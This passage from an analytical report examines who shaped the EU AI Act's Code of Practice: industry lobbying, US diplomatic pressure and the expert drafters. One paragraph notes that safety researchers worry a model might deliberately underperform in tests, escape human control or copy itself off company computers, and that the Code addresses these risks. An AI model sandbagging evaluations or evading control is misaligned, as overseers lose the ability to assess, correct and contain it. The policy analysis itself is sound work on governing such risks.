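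Companies could also influence the drafters without asking for anything specific. Few people would have taken the Code seriously if no large developer had signed it, so the drafters had a reason to avoid provisions that might drive companies away. Before the final version, a civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the aim was to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Meta still decided not to sign. If the drafters softened a provision because they expected companies to object, the companies' submissions would not show it.

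### Pressure from Washington

The American government's position had reversed since 2023, when it presented the pledges as a first step towards binding rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill" the AI industry. The same month, President Trump threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies.

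Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter in April opposing the Code. The diplomats considered the Code too burdensome and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, pushed for a pause in implementing the Act.

The Commission softened its tone but kept to its timetable. At the Paris summit, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In July, companies asked for a delay. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August as planned. Virkkunen said that stakeholders had helped design the finished Code and that it met their needs.

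News of the letter came more than a month after the third draft, so the letter is unlikely to have caused the drafters to demote discrimination or soften the copyright measures. It could have contributed to the later changes, but no published document connects it to any particular provision.

### The experts' own influence

Most of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs worked in computer science or AI governance, and most belonged to institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, also led the *International AI Safety Report*. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group on governance, worked at a think tank that studies how to regulate advanced AI.

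The drafters' expertise explains some of the Code better than the pledges or corporate lobbying do. Safety researchers have long worried that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, escape human control or copy itself off a company's computers, and the Code covers all three. The developers did not ask for such measures in their published papers. The drafters' own judgement, perhaps with support from civil society or the AI Office, is also the more likely reason they kept provisions that the companies opposed, such as those on outside assessment and harmful manipulation.

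Experts' influence is harder to separate from developers' in the Code's general method, in which a company sets limits, tests its model and decides whether to go ahead. The drafters drew on companies' own frameworks, but researchers had helped to develop the ideas in them. Anthropic's first framework, for example, drew on work by the non-profit evaluation group now called METR.

Anderljung was also the first author of the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared in early July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement. It recommended risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, decisions based on the results, and monitoring after release. All four are now in the Code. The co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the paper could support either account of where the Code's method came from. Developers and researchers had worked out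 much of that method together before the White House or the EU put it in writing.

The experts had limited freedom, because the AI Office gave them legal advice and the Commission had to assess the result. They could answer many of the remaining questions, but they signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them until 10 July 2030 from disclosing details of the drafting without the AI Office's written approval.
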